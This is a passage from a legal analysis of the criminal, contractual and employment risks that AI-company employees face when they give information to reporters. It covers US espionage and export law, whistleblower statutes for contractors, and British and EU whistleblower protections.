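Juries may never hear why a source leaked. Daniel Ellsberg worked for a defense contractor, the RAND Corporation, when he copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. At his trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had done it, but the prosecutor objected and the judge did not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

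Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking. An employee who has classified evidence of a crime can challenge the classification under the order, but the order does not permit her to ignore it. If she goes to a reporter first, she risks prison on the assumption that a court will later agree with her about the classification and that this will be enough to acquit her.

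Motive can still influence whether prosecutors bring a case and what sentence a judge imposes, and sentences vary a great deal. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, received five years and three months in 2018 for mailing a news site one report about Russian attempts to interfere in an American election. On December 4, 2026, a judge sentenced John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, to six months for sending classified information to relatives (Kunzelman, 2026, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*). Bolton's case did not concern a leak to the press, so it is a poor guide to what a newspaper's source could expect.

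### *Snepp* and the loss of earnings

The government can also take money from former insiders without charging them with a crime. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had served in Vietnam, signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After he resigned, he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

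In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding by six votes to three that Snepp had breached a position of trust by skipping prepublication review. It imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which meant that he had to hand all of them to the government. The Court reasoned that ordinary damages would be hard to measure and that losing the profits would deter others from doing the same.

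How far this applies to an AI employee depends on which forms she has signed. An employee who signs Form 312 assigns to the government any payment she receives for disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement. People who get access to intelligence sources and methods normally sign a second form, which requires them to submit related writing for review before they show it to anyone unauthorized. An employee who signed the second form and later sold an unreviewed memoir could lose her earnings even if the book disclosed no classified information.

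An ordinary press source has no earnings to lose, because newspapers rarely pay.

### The prosecution of Aurelio Perez-Lugones

Two cases from 2026 show how the government pursues contractors whom it accuses of leaking. Neither involves an AI company.

Aurelio Perez-Lugones was a systems engineer with a top secret clearance at a government contractor in Maryland. According to The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*, an FBI affidavit accuses him of pasting a screenshot of a classified intelligence report into a Word document and printing it. Agents searched his home and car in January 2026 and found papers marked "SECRET", one of them in a lunchbox. The FBI identified five occasions when he had opened classified information that then appeared in Washington Post articles by Hannah Natanson, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum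 Opinion and Order* (2026).

Prosecutors at first charged the former government contractor only with keeping national defense information, which did not require them to prove that he had given it to anyone. Two weeks later, a grand jury added five counts of sending it to a reporter. Each of the six counts carries up to ten years in prison, according to *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026). The indictment reproduces messages between him and the reporter, including one in which he said he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. They had used Signal and set their messages to delete after a day.

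Prosecutors have treated Perez-Lugones's motive as a reason for suspicion, telling a court that he had admitted mishandling classified information and was angry about "recent government activity". They also argued that he should stay in jail because he could pass on what was "stored in his head" (Polantz and Cole, 2026, *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'*). On May 4, Judge Michael Maddox called that fear too speculative and ordered his release, with home confinement, electronic monitoring and an internet ban. Perez-Lugones has pleaded not guilty. Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026) gave his trial date as February 22, which would be in 2027.

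In a similar case, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top secret clearance, on October 23. Prosecutors charged him with giving secrets to Aída Chávez, who publishes an online newsletter, but the charge remains unproven. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) reports the allegation that he repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to his duties. Prosecutors describe Chávez as his girlfriend, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026).

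#### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

On January 14, six days after arresting Perez-Lugones, FBI agents searched Natanson's home in Virginia. They took her phone, two laptops, a portable drive, an audio recorder and a running watch. *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) calls this the first search of a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation. Prosecutors have not charged Natanson or the Post.

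The government usually needs a subpoena to obtain a journalist's materials, and the journalist can contest it before handing anything over. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 forbids officials to search for or seize such materials, with some exceptions. Magistrate Judge William Porter approved the warrant after rejecting earlier versions, and later learned that prosecutors had not mentioned the Act to him. In February he decided to search the devices himself and give prosecutors only what the warrant covered. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that decision in May, noting that perhaps a handful of the more than a thousand documents were relevant.

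Porter began his review on May 18. In a May 26 order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026) said that the review was continuing and that Natanson could have her recorder back. No later ruling was found.

The two rulings protect Natanson's other sources more than Perez-Lugones, since prosecutors can still receive anything on the devices that relates to him. Natanson had more than 1,200 confidential sources. If an AI employee talks to a reporter about an ordinary company matter, the government could likewise obtain her messages because someone else gave the same reporter a military secret. Justice Department rules in force since May 2025 also allow search warrants over leaks of unclassified information, according to Porter's February ruling, *In re Natanson search Opinion and order* (2026).

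### Controlled information that is not classified

Much defense work involves information that is sensitive but not secret enough to classify. The table lists the main kinds of information an employee of an AI contractor may have and the possible consequences of giving each kind to a reporter.

| Information | How it gets that status | Main legal risk from a press leak |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | A government official classifies it | Prosecution, loss of clearance, loss of earnings |
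| National defense information | It concerns defense and the government keeps it closely held | Prosecution, even without a marking |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts it | Dismissal and loss of access; prosecution only if another law provides for it |
| Other details of a defense contract | A clause in the contract restricts release | Dismissal or a contract claim |
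| Export-controlled technology | The Commerce or State Department lists or restricts it | Prosecution or fines for an unlicensed export |
| The company's own deliberations | The employee's confidentiality agreement | Dismissal or a contract claim |

Controlled unclassified information has to come from the government or from work done for it. Examples include technical manuals for military equipment and some details of how a network is protected. The federal rules exclude what a company creates for itself and keeps on its own systems, so a lab cannot make its safety reports controlled information by labeling them that way. Leaking controlled information is not a crime in itself, though it may break a more specific law, such as the export rules.

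Many defense contracts restrict even more than this. A standard Defense Department clause, 252.204-7000, forbids the contractor to release *any* unclassified information about the contract or a related program unless the contracting officer approves, the information was already public, or it comes from certain basic research. Such a clause could bar the contractor from disclosing how many soldiers use a chatbot.

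The clause binds the company rather than the employee. The government would complain to the company, which would probably discipline her under her own confidentiality agreement. Some contracts may not include the clause. OpenAI's 2025 defense agreement, for example, was an "other transaction", which does not automatically include the standard contract terms, so the two sides could negotiate their own.

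### Export controls and the effect of publication

Export controls restrict who outside the United States can receive certain technology. They can also apply inside the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there can count as exporting it. An employee who sends technical files to a Canadian reporter may therefore be exporting them, even if both people are in San Francisco. A willful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

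In June 2026 the Trump administration used these powers against two AI models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, and the administration imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic then cut off public access everywhere, saying it could not block foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories on June 26. It withdrew the controls entirely on June 30 but reserved the right to reconsider.

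An Anthropic employee who gave a foreign journalist access to either model during those two weeks would have taken a serious risk, and the later withdrawal of the controls would not necessarily have excused her. Telling the same journalist how managers had reacted to the government's demand would not have carried the same risk, because an account of a meeting is not technology. The episode shows that a model can become export-controlled very quickly, so the rules an employee relied on last month may no longer apply.

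The Commerce Department's rules do not apply to unclassified technology that has been published, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on freely. They also exempt a manuscript sent to a newspaper's editors with the intention that they publish it. A source could argue that this exemption covers her technical explanation, and the rules do not expressly require her employer's consent. The argument is weaker if she sends 200 pages of code and the newspaper prints two sentences, because the rest never becomes public. The State Department, which controls military technology under separate rules, takes the stricter view that publishing such data requires government approval.

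Prior publication protects an employee far less when the information is classified, because a leak does not declassify it. If a newspaper has already reported how a military unit uses a model, a cleared employee who confirms the story to a second reporter may be making a new unauthorized disclosure.

### Reporting problems on a government contract

A federal contract also gives a company's employees some protection they would not otherwise have. Two statutes forbid federal contractors to retaliate against whistleblowers. Section 4701 of Title 10 covers contractors for the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of Title 41 covers contractors for most civilian agencies. According to the National Law Review (2026), both protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of any of these:

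- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- gross waste of federal money
- abuse of authority in connection with such a contract or grant
- a breach of the laws or rules that apply to it
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The danger to public health or safety need not involve a violation of law, and the wording does not require it to arise from the contract. An engineer who works on billing at an AI company, and who probably falls outside California's section 1107.1, might therefore be able to report a dangerous model under section 4701 just because her employer sells to the Pentagon. The employer would probably reply that Congress was concerned only with dangers related to the contract. It might also argue that an "other transaction" like OpenAI's is not a contract for this purpose. Both points are unsettled enough that she should get legal advice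 before reporting.

The protected recipients include members of Congress, congressional committee staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, federal officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement agencies, courts, and people inside the company who investigate misconduct. The press is not on the list, and a court would probably read the list as strictly as the Ninth Circuit read the one in *Tides v. Boeing*. An employee who faces retaliation generally has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general and may later sue in federal court. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

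Neither statute covers intelligence agencies, which include the NSA even though it is part of the Defense Department. The exclusion extends to a contractor's employee if she is reporting on an intelligence agency's activities or learned the facts while working for one. A separate law, section 3234 of Title 50, protects employees of intelligence contractors who report to certain officials or to Congress's intelligence committees. But the executive branch enforces that law, and an employee generally cannot take her case to court.

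#### Executive Order 14438

Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026, could make it more awkward to go to Congress. It requires federal contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or the agency considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts.

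The order does not mention employees, and it cannot override the whistleblower statutes. A researcher who takes evidence of waste to a congressional committee is still protected, and her company generally cannot make her ask permission first. But the order gives a nervous company a reason to discourage such contacts. The statutes also contain a narrow exception for retaliation that a federal official lawfully ordered and had no choice but to order. No court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could fall within that exception. The question may come up soon, because the incoming Democratic majorities plan to examine federal contracts closely.

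#### The bill to expand contractor protections

Congress has been considering the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would close some of these gaps. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, without objection on May 21, 2026. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would delete the intelligence exclusion from both statutes and protect people who refuse an order to break the law. It would also deny executive branch officials any authority to request retaliation, removing the exception that makes Executive Order 14438 troublesome.

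The House has been less willing to include intelligence work, and the bill it passed, H.R. 5578, leaves out intelligence contractors, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. On November 30 the House also debated the Senate's version, which won a voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the bill's sponsor on the floor, then pointed out that too few members were present, and the House postponed a recorded vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). No result had turned up by December 5. Like Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, this bill will lapse in early January unless both chambers have agreed on one text.

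Neither chamber's bill would help a press source. The Senate text leaves the list of protected recipients as it is.

### Why even a lawyer may need a clearance

Although an employee can normally tell a lawyer everything about company secrets, telling a lawyer classified information can be illegal. Attorney-client privilege stops others from forcing the lawyer to reveal what she said, but it does not authorize him to receive classified information. Form 312 allows her to share it only with an authorized person, and a lawyer without a clearance is "not entitled to receive" it under section 793. The immunity in section 1833(b) would not help, because it covers only trade secret law.

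Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project also warns, in the Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*, that it is "especially risky" to tell a lawyer classified intelligence information unless the lawyer has an appropriate clearance. He advises settling in advance what the client can lawfully say.

The employee can begin by telling a lawyer only unclassified facts, such as that she holds a clearance, works for a certain company, and thinks something on a project is unlawful. The lawyer can then tell her which inspector general handles the matter and how to reach a secure channel. If he needs the classified details, he must either find out whether the agency will clear him or hand the case to a lawyer who already has a clearance and whom the agency will approve for this information. That takes time, and the agency she is complaining about may control the decision.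 This weakness in the official route is one reason people in her position are tempted to go to a newspaper.

### Disclosure D

In disclosure D, the researcher tells a reporter how a military unit uses her company's model. She learned this on a project that required a clearance. This is the most dangerous of the four sample disclosures. The information is probably classified, and even if nobody marked it classified, it may well be national defense information. She had lawful access, so prosecutors would charge her under section 793(d).

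To convict an employee who leaked from memory, prosecutors would have to prove that she had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help another country. That would be easy if she had named a military unit and its targets, but harder if she had said only that soldiers use her company's model to summarize reports. Even then, she could lose her security clearance and any job that requires one.

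Suppose she went to the reporter because the unit was using the model to choose targets with no human check, and she believed this broke the law. Her belief would not be a defense under section 793, and neither contractor statute protects a disclosure to the press. If she had taken the same facts to the Defense Department's inspector general through a secure channel, section 4701 would have protected her job, unless the project was for an intelligence agency.

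An employee who learned of the military's use of her company's AI from an unclassified company presentation would face much less risk under the Espionage Act than one who learned of it from classified material. A contract clause could still restrict what the company's staff may release.

### A cleared employee who leaks only disclosure A

Suppose the same researcher says nothing about the military project and tells the reporter only that managers released a consumer model over staff objections. Her clearance does not make that dispute a government secret, so neither the Espionage Act nor Form 312 applies, and she can discuss it with any lawyer.

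An employee who tells the press that staff objected has to be careful about explaining why. If the staff relied on a score from a classified government test, repeating their reasons could reveal the score.

She also has more to lose than a colleague without a clearance. Under the government's clearance guidelines, releasing an employer's proprietary information without authorization is a sign that someone may be unreliable. Contractors must report such unfavorable information about their cleared staff, so the company may not be free to deal with the leak quietly. If the government revoked her clearance, she could appeal administratively but would have little prospect in court, because in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court left such judgments largely to the executive branch.

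## When the employee works in Britain or the European Union

Google DeepMind is based in London, Mistral is based in Paris, and OpenAI and Anthropic have staff in London and Dublin. These employees may be much freer to talk to a reporter than AI employees in California, because British and EU whistleblower laws protect some disclosures to the press.

They are also harder to fire, because Britain and most EU countries have no at-will employment. A British employee normally has to work for two years before she can claim unfair dismissal, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. But a whistleblower can claim from her first day, and her compensation is not capped.

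Switzerland is outside both systems. Its parliament rejected a whistleblower bill in 2020, so a researcher in Zurich depends on general employment law. Swiss courts usually expect an employee to go to her employer first, then to the authorities, and to the press only as a last resort. Revealing a trade secret that she has a duty to keep can also be a crime.

### The British tests for telling a reporter

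Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker must first make a "qualifying disclosure". She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and a cover-up of any of these. The danger need not involve lawbreaking or arise in Britain, so a London researcher could qualify by disclosing a danger from a model that her colleagues trained in San Francisco.

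The remaining conditions depend on whom she tells. If she tells a reporter, she has to satisfy section 43G or section 43H. Under both, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Section 43G also requires at least one of the following:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports the problem internally or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list.
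- The list has no regulator for the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to hide or destroy evidence if she reports it internally.
- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or to a prescribed person.

Section 43G sets no waiting period after an earlier report. When the employment tribunal decides whether going to the press was reasonable, it considers how the employer or regulator responded to that report, or could reasonably have been expected to respond. It also considers how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, who received the information, and whether the leak broke a duty of confidentiality that the company owed to someone else, such as a customer.

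Section 43H drops the three alternatives if the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature", which the Act does not define. Test results showing that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon would be a strong candidate, but an exaggerated score on a coding benchmark would not.

Parliament removed a separate requirement of good faith in 2013. An employee who leaked because of a grudge against a manager can therefore still win a claim, though a tribunal can reduce the compensation by up to a quarter.

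Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This covers exit agreements as well as employment contracts. A non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's old one could not stop a London employee from making a disclosure that met the tests above.

Section 43J applies to agreements, but British judges also recognize a duty of confidence where there is no agreement. A source sued for breaching that duty can argue that publication was in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave the Daily Express internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish because an unreliable machine could lead to wrongful convictions. A source who leaked an AI company's failed safety tests could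 make a similar argument.

### Josie Stewart and the BBC

Few British whistleblowers have won a case over a leak to journalists. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, worked in the department's crisis center after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. According to the Law Gazette, she spoke anonymously to the BBC that December, criticizing the government's handling of the evacuation, then sent a journalist screenshots of two emails marked "official sensitive". The emails suggested that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had been involved in evacuating a pet charity.

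A BBC journalist accidentally exposed her by posting one of the emails on social media with the email account's name visible, according to the BBC's *Kabul evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case*. The Foreign Office withdrew her security clearance, and she lost her job.

In a preliminary ruling, the Employment Tribunal (2023) noted that workers in the vast majority of its whistleblowing cases had raised their concerns with their employers. Stewart had not, so she relied on sections 43G and 43H. In February 2025 the tribunal ruled that the department had unfairly dismissed her and unlawfully removed her clearance, as Markson (2025) reported in *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*. It found that going to the BBC was reasonable, partly because another official's allegations were already public and ministers were disputing them. The whistleblowing charity Protect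 called the case "unusual and hugely significant".

This decision does not bind other tribunals, and Stewart had a strong case because lives were at risk. An AI researcher's case would be most like Stewart's if the company had publicly denied a danger that its own tests had found. But Stewart disclosed nothing a competitor could use, and a tribunal might be less sympathetic to someone who leaked a model's design.

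### Official secrets and computer misuse

A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors and their staff as well as to officials. It forbids damaging disclosures about defense, among other subjects, even if they are made in the public interest. A London researcher who made disclosure D, about a British military unit, would probably lose her whistleblower protection and could be prosecuted.

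The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access data without authority. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that someone allowed to open certain customer accounts could commit this offense by opening others. An employer's instructions can therefore matter even if its software lets the employee in. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court left open whether such instructions matter under the US computer crime statute.

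That weakens the case of the researcher in disclosure C, who copied a report from a restricted folder. She could argue that she committed the crime by accessing the report, not by disclosing it, so the disclosure still qualified. But the company could say that it fired her for the access. This argument succeeded in *Bolton School v. Evans* (2006), in which a teacher had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure.

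Recent reform has done little for press sources. The Employment Rights Act 2025 did not loosen the tests in sections 43G and 43H, although under it a report of sexual harassment has expressly counted as a qualifying disclosure since April 2026. The Act also provides for extending the time limit for most tribunal claims from three months to six, but an employee should check whether that change is in force before relying on it.

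### When EU law protects a public disclosure

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns such a breach.

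Article 15 allows her to go public in two situations. In one, she has reported the breach to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. A company might argue that an authority took appropriate action by opening an investigation, even if the investigation produced nothing.

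The employee can also go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it could cause irreversible damage. The same applies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company. The directive's preamble gives disclosure to the media as an example of going public.

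If she meets these conditions, Article 21 protects her from dismissal. It also protects her from liability for defamation, copyright infringement, breach of contract and disclosing trade secrets, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to journalists.

Article 21 also protects her from liability for how she got the material, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. A researcher who copied a file in breach of company policy could be immune, but one who stole a colleague's password might not be. If the company punishes her after the disclosure, it has to prove it had a justified reason.

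The protection does not extend to classified information, and member states keep their powers over national security.

#### France and Ireland

Member states can go further than the directive. French law protects people who reveal a threat to the public interest, and Irish law protects people who reveal a danger to health or safety. Both laws can apply even if nobody has broken a law. A researcher in Paris or Dublin therefore may not have to identify a breach of EU law, though both countries set conditions for going to the press.

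### How AI Act breaches came under the directive

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date.

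Before then, an employee had to connect an AI Act breach to a subject the directive already covered. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reported the European Commission's warning that protection against retaliation would not apply automatically until that date.

Just before the deadline, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and was due to take effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It did not amend Article 87 or move the general start date, so the whistleblower protection started on schedule.

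The website artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement the change. An employee generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. She could argue that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which is binding without national legislation, but she would be safer if her country had already updated its whistleblower law.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models since the same day. Wilson Sonsini (2026) put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People who work with these developers can report breaches to the office anonymously, in any EU language, through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A report to an EU body counts as an external report under the directive, so an employee who uses the tool and gets no appropriate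 response in time can then go to a newspaper.

### The Trade Secrets Directive

Directive 2016/943 harmonizes trade secret law across the EU. Under Article 5, a court must dismiss a claim if the person disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression, or to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" while acting to protect the general public interest.

Article 5 is broader than the Whistleblower Directive because it covers wrongdoing that is not illegal and does not require the source to report it to anyone first. But it is only a defense to a trade secret claim, so it does not protect her job or release her from her contract. The freedom of expression exception is also limited, because a court still has to weigh that freedom against the company's rights.

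### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, shows how that weighing works. The court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, Switzerland and every EU country. It hears cases against governments rather than companies, but national judges must take the Convention into account in disputes between private parties.

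Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Luxembourg. In May 2012 a French television program used documents from another employee to show how Luxembourg had approved very low taxes for multinational companies. Halet then contacted the program's journalist and gave him 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC identified and dismissed him. The Luxembourg courts convicted him of several crimes, and the appeal court reduced his sentence to a fine of €1,000.

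The Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It applied six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

| Criterion | Finding in *Halet* | Likely argument over an AI leak |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The tax practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so he could go straight to the media | Whether managers or a regulator could have dealt with the danger |
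| Authenticity | Nobody disputed that the documents were genuine | Whether she checked what she could before speaking |
| Good faith | He did not act for profit or to harm PwC | Whether she had a grudge or expected a reward |
| Public interest | The returns helped people understand an important debate | Whether she revealed a real danger or only office gossip |
| Harm | PwC, its clients and professional secrecy all suffered, but the public interest outweighed this | Whether competitors or criminals could use the details |
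| Penalty | A criminal conviction on top of dismissal was disproportionate, despite the small fine | Whether the company fired her, sued her or had her prosecuted |

The Luxembourg appeals court had discounted the leak because the tax returns revealed nothing "essential, new and previously unknown". The Grand Chamber rejected that approach because people sometimes have to raise the alarm more than once before anyone acts. Its reasoning would help an AI employee who confirms a danger that another source has already described.

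The Grand Chamber also held that the public interest is strongest for illegal conduct, weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still for information that merely feeds a public controversy. Four of the dissenting judges called the last category excessively vague. Their objection has merit because an employee can seldom predict how a court will weigh a controversy. Halet himself did not learn that he was protected until more than six years after his first conviction.

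### Disclosures A and B in London and Dublin

In London, disclosure A might not be a qualifying disclosure if the researcher says only that managers overruled staff objections to a release. She would also need to say why the staff objected, for example that the model could help someone make a weapon. If she had already raised the same danger with her managers, she would meet one of the alternatives in section 43G and would have a good claim as long as going to the press was reasonable. A colleague's complaint to managers would not count.

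An employee in Dublin could rely on Irish law if she disclosed a danger to health or safety, or on the AI Act if the company had failed to assess a serious risk. Either way, she would normally need to report the problem before going to the press, or show that the danger was imminent or manifest. Otherwise, she could still cite *Halet*, but her protection would be much less certain.

If the test results in disclosure B's slide deck revealed a serious danger, sending the slides with those results to a reporter could be protected in both London and Dublin. But a London tribunal could find it unreasonable to send the architecture slides, and in Dublin she would struggle to show that sending them was necessary to reveal a breach.

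The safest course in Dublin would be to send the results to the AI Office, wait for the deadline to pass, and give the reporter only the slides that show the breach. If the AI Office had not taken appropriate action, she would have a strong defense to an Irish trade secret claim.

### Contracts under California law and lawsuits in the United States

American companies sometimes write California law into the contracts or share agreements of their European staff, but this does not remove local protections. The Employment Rights Act applies to someone who works in Britain whatever law her contract names. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, a choice of law cannot take away the mandatory protections of the country where an employee habitually works. The Whistleblower Directive also prevents an employee from signing away her rights in advance, including through an arbitration clause.

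British and EU rules generally require an employer to sue an employee in the country where she lives. English judges have sometimes ordered American companies to stop suing London employees in the United States. In *Petter v. EMC* (2015), the Court of Appeal did this for a manager whose share agreement required disputes to go to court in Massachusetts.

An American judge does not have to accept those limits. If the employee agreed to the jurisdiction of California's courts, a judge there might hear the case. The employee could argue that section 43J reflects a fundamental British policy that should override the contract's choice of California law. That argument would not defeat a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which can apply to conduct abroad if an act furthering the misappropriation took place in the United States. Sending the slides to a reporter in San Francisco might count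 as such an act.

A company that wins in an American court might have trouble collecting, because a European court would apply its own rules before enforcing the judgment. EU countries also had until May 2026 to implement a directive that bars their courts from enforcing foreign judgments from abusive lawsuits meant to silence people on public matters. A well-founded claim over leaked architecture would probably not count as abusive.

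But the company would not need a European court to go after assets in the United States. A London researcher may have most of her savings in her American employer's shares, and she may want to travel to California or work there again.

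## How an employer proves the leak and what it can recover

A California company can fire an employee because it suspects that she is a newspaper's source, but to win damages it has to prove that she disclosed the information and that her contract or trade secret law prohibited the disclosure. For most kinds of award, it also has to prove how much the disclosure cost it.

In a civil case, the company must prove that each of these is more likely than not, and it can rely on circumstantial evidence. Suppose forty people opened a slide deck in the week before a newspaper described it. The access log alone would not prove which of them was the source. If one of them also emailed the deck to her personal account that week and called the reporter twice from her work phone, a jury could reasonably conclude that she was the source.

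### Evidence the company can collect itself

A company can generally search its own laptops, phones, email accounts and servers, especially if it has warned employees in a written policy that it might. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court held that an employee who had signed such a policy could not expect privacy even in a work computer he kept at home. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), another appeals court let an employer use emails that an employee had sent to her own lawyer from a work computer. She lost attorney-client privilege because the company had warned staff that it could read their messages.

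Many employment agreements require staff to cooperate with internal investigations. The constitutional right to silence does not bind private employers, so the company can usually fire an at-will employee who refuses to answer questions.

For personal phones, section 980 of the California Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's private messages and accounts. But an employer may request material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and a company would use this exception to defend phone checks like OpenAI's. The section protects an employee who refuses a request only if the request is unlawful, so it doesn't protect someone who refuses a request that falls under the exception.

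California law forbids some other methods. A company may not record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, or demand that an employee take a lie detector test. In 2006, investigators looking for the source of boardroom leaks at Hewlett-Packard tricked phone companies into handing over the call records of directors and journalists. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil claims.

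### What the company gains by suing

Once it sues, the company can use discovery, the court-enforceable exchange of evidence, to demand the employee's relevant personal messages and question her under oath. If she fears prosecution, she can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment. A jury in a federal civil case may hold that silence against her, but California's evidence rules forbid a jury in state court from doing so.

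The employee must also preserve relevant evidence once she can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a federal judge finds that she destroyed messages to keep them from the company, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the messages would have hurt her case, or enter judgment against her.

The company has a reason to prefer federal court. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the DTSA, unlike California law, does not require a company to identify its trade secret with reasonable particularity before demanding evidence about the secret.

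A company that does not know who leaked can sue unnamed "Doe" defendants and use subpoenas to identify them. Apple tried this in 2004.

### *O'Grady v. Superior Court*

That November, two websites, PowerPage and AppleInsider, described an unreleased Apple device for connecting musical instruments to a Mac. Much of the information came from a slide presentation that Apple had marked confidential. Apple sued the unknown sources in a California state court and subpoenaed the company that handled email for PowerPage's publisher, Jason O'Grady. The trial judge let the subpoena go ahead.

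In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), the California Court of Appeal ruled against Apple for three reasons.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, generally forbids email providers to disclose the contents of customers' messages, and the court found no exception for a private company's subpoena in a civil case.

**California's shield law protected the websites.** The state constitution and section 1070 of the Evidence Code prevent a judge from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. The court held that this protection covered people who gathered and published news online.

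Journalists also have a constitutional privilege, which a judge weighs against the company's need for the information. Apple had not exhausted its other options. It had interviewed employees with access to the slides but had not questioned them under oath.

Apple argued that nobody has a right to publish trade secrets. The court answered that information can be both a trade secret and newsworthy, so calling it a secret did not remove the journalists' protection.

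The shield law makes it hard for a company to identify a source through the reporter, but the source cannot invoke it, so the company can still ask her under oath whether she spoke to the newspaper.

The limits on email providers cover the contents of messages, not records of when an account sent them or to whom. They also do not stop a company from reading its own email system. A judge can order an employee who is a party to the case to produce her messages. In *Negro v. Superior Court* (2014), the same appeals court held that a provider can release messages if the account holder consents, even if a court ordered her to consent.

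Reporters have weaker protection in federal court. When a company sues under the DTSA, federal privilege rules apply, and Congress has not passed a general shield law. The Ninth Circuit recognizes only a qualified privilege. *Shoen v. Shoen* (1995) requires a company seeking a journalist's unpublished material to show at least that it has exhausted other reasonable sources and that the material is clearly relevant to an important issue. In a California civil case, a reporter who is not a party can refuse to provide such material no matter how much the company needs it.

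### The anti-SLAPP motion

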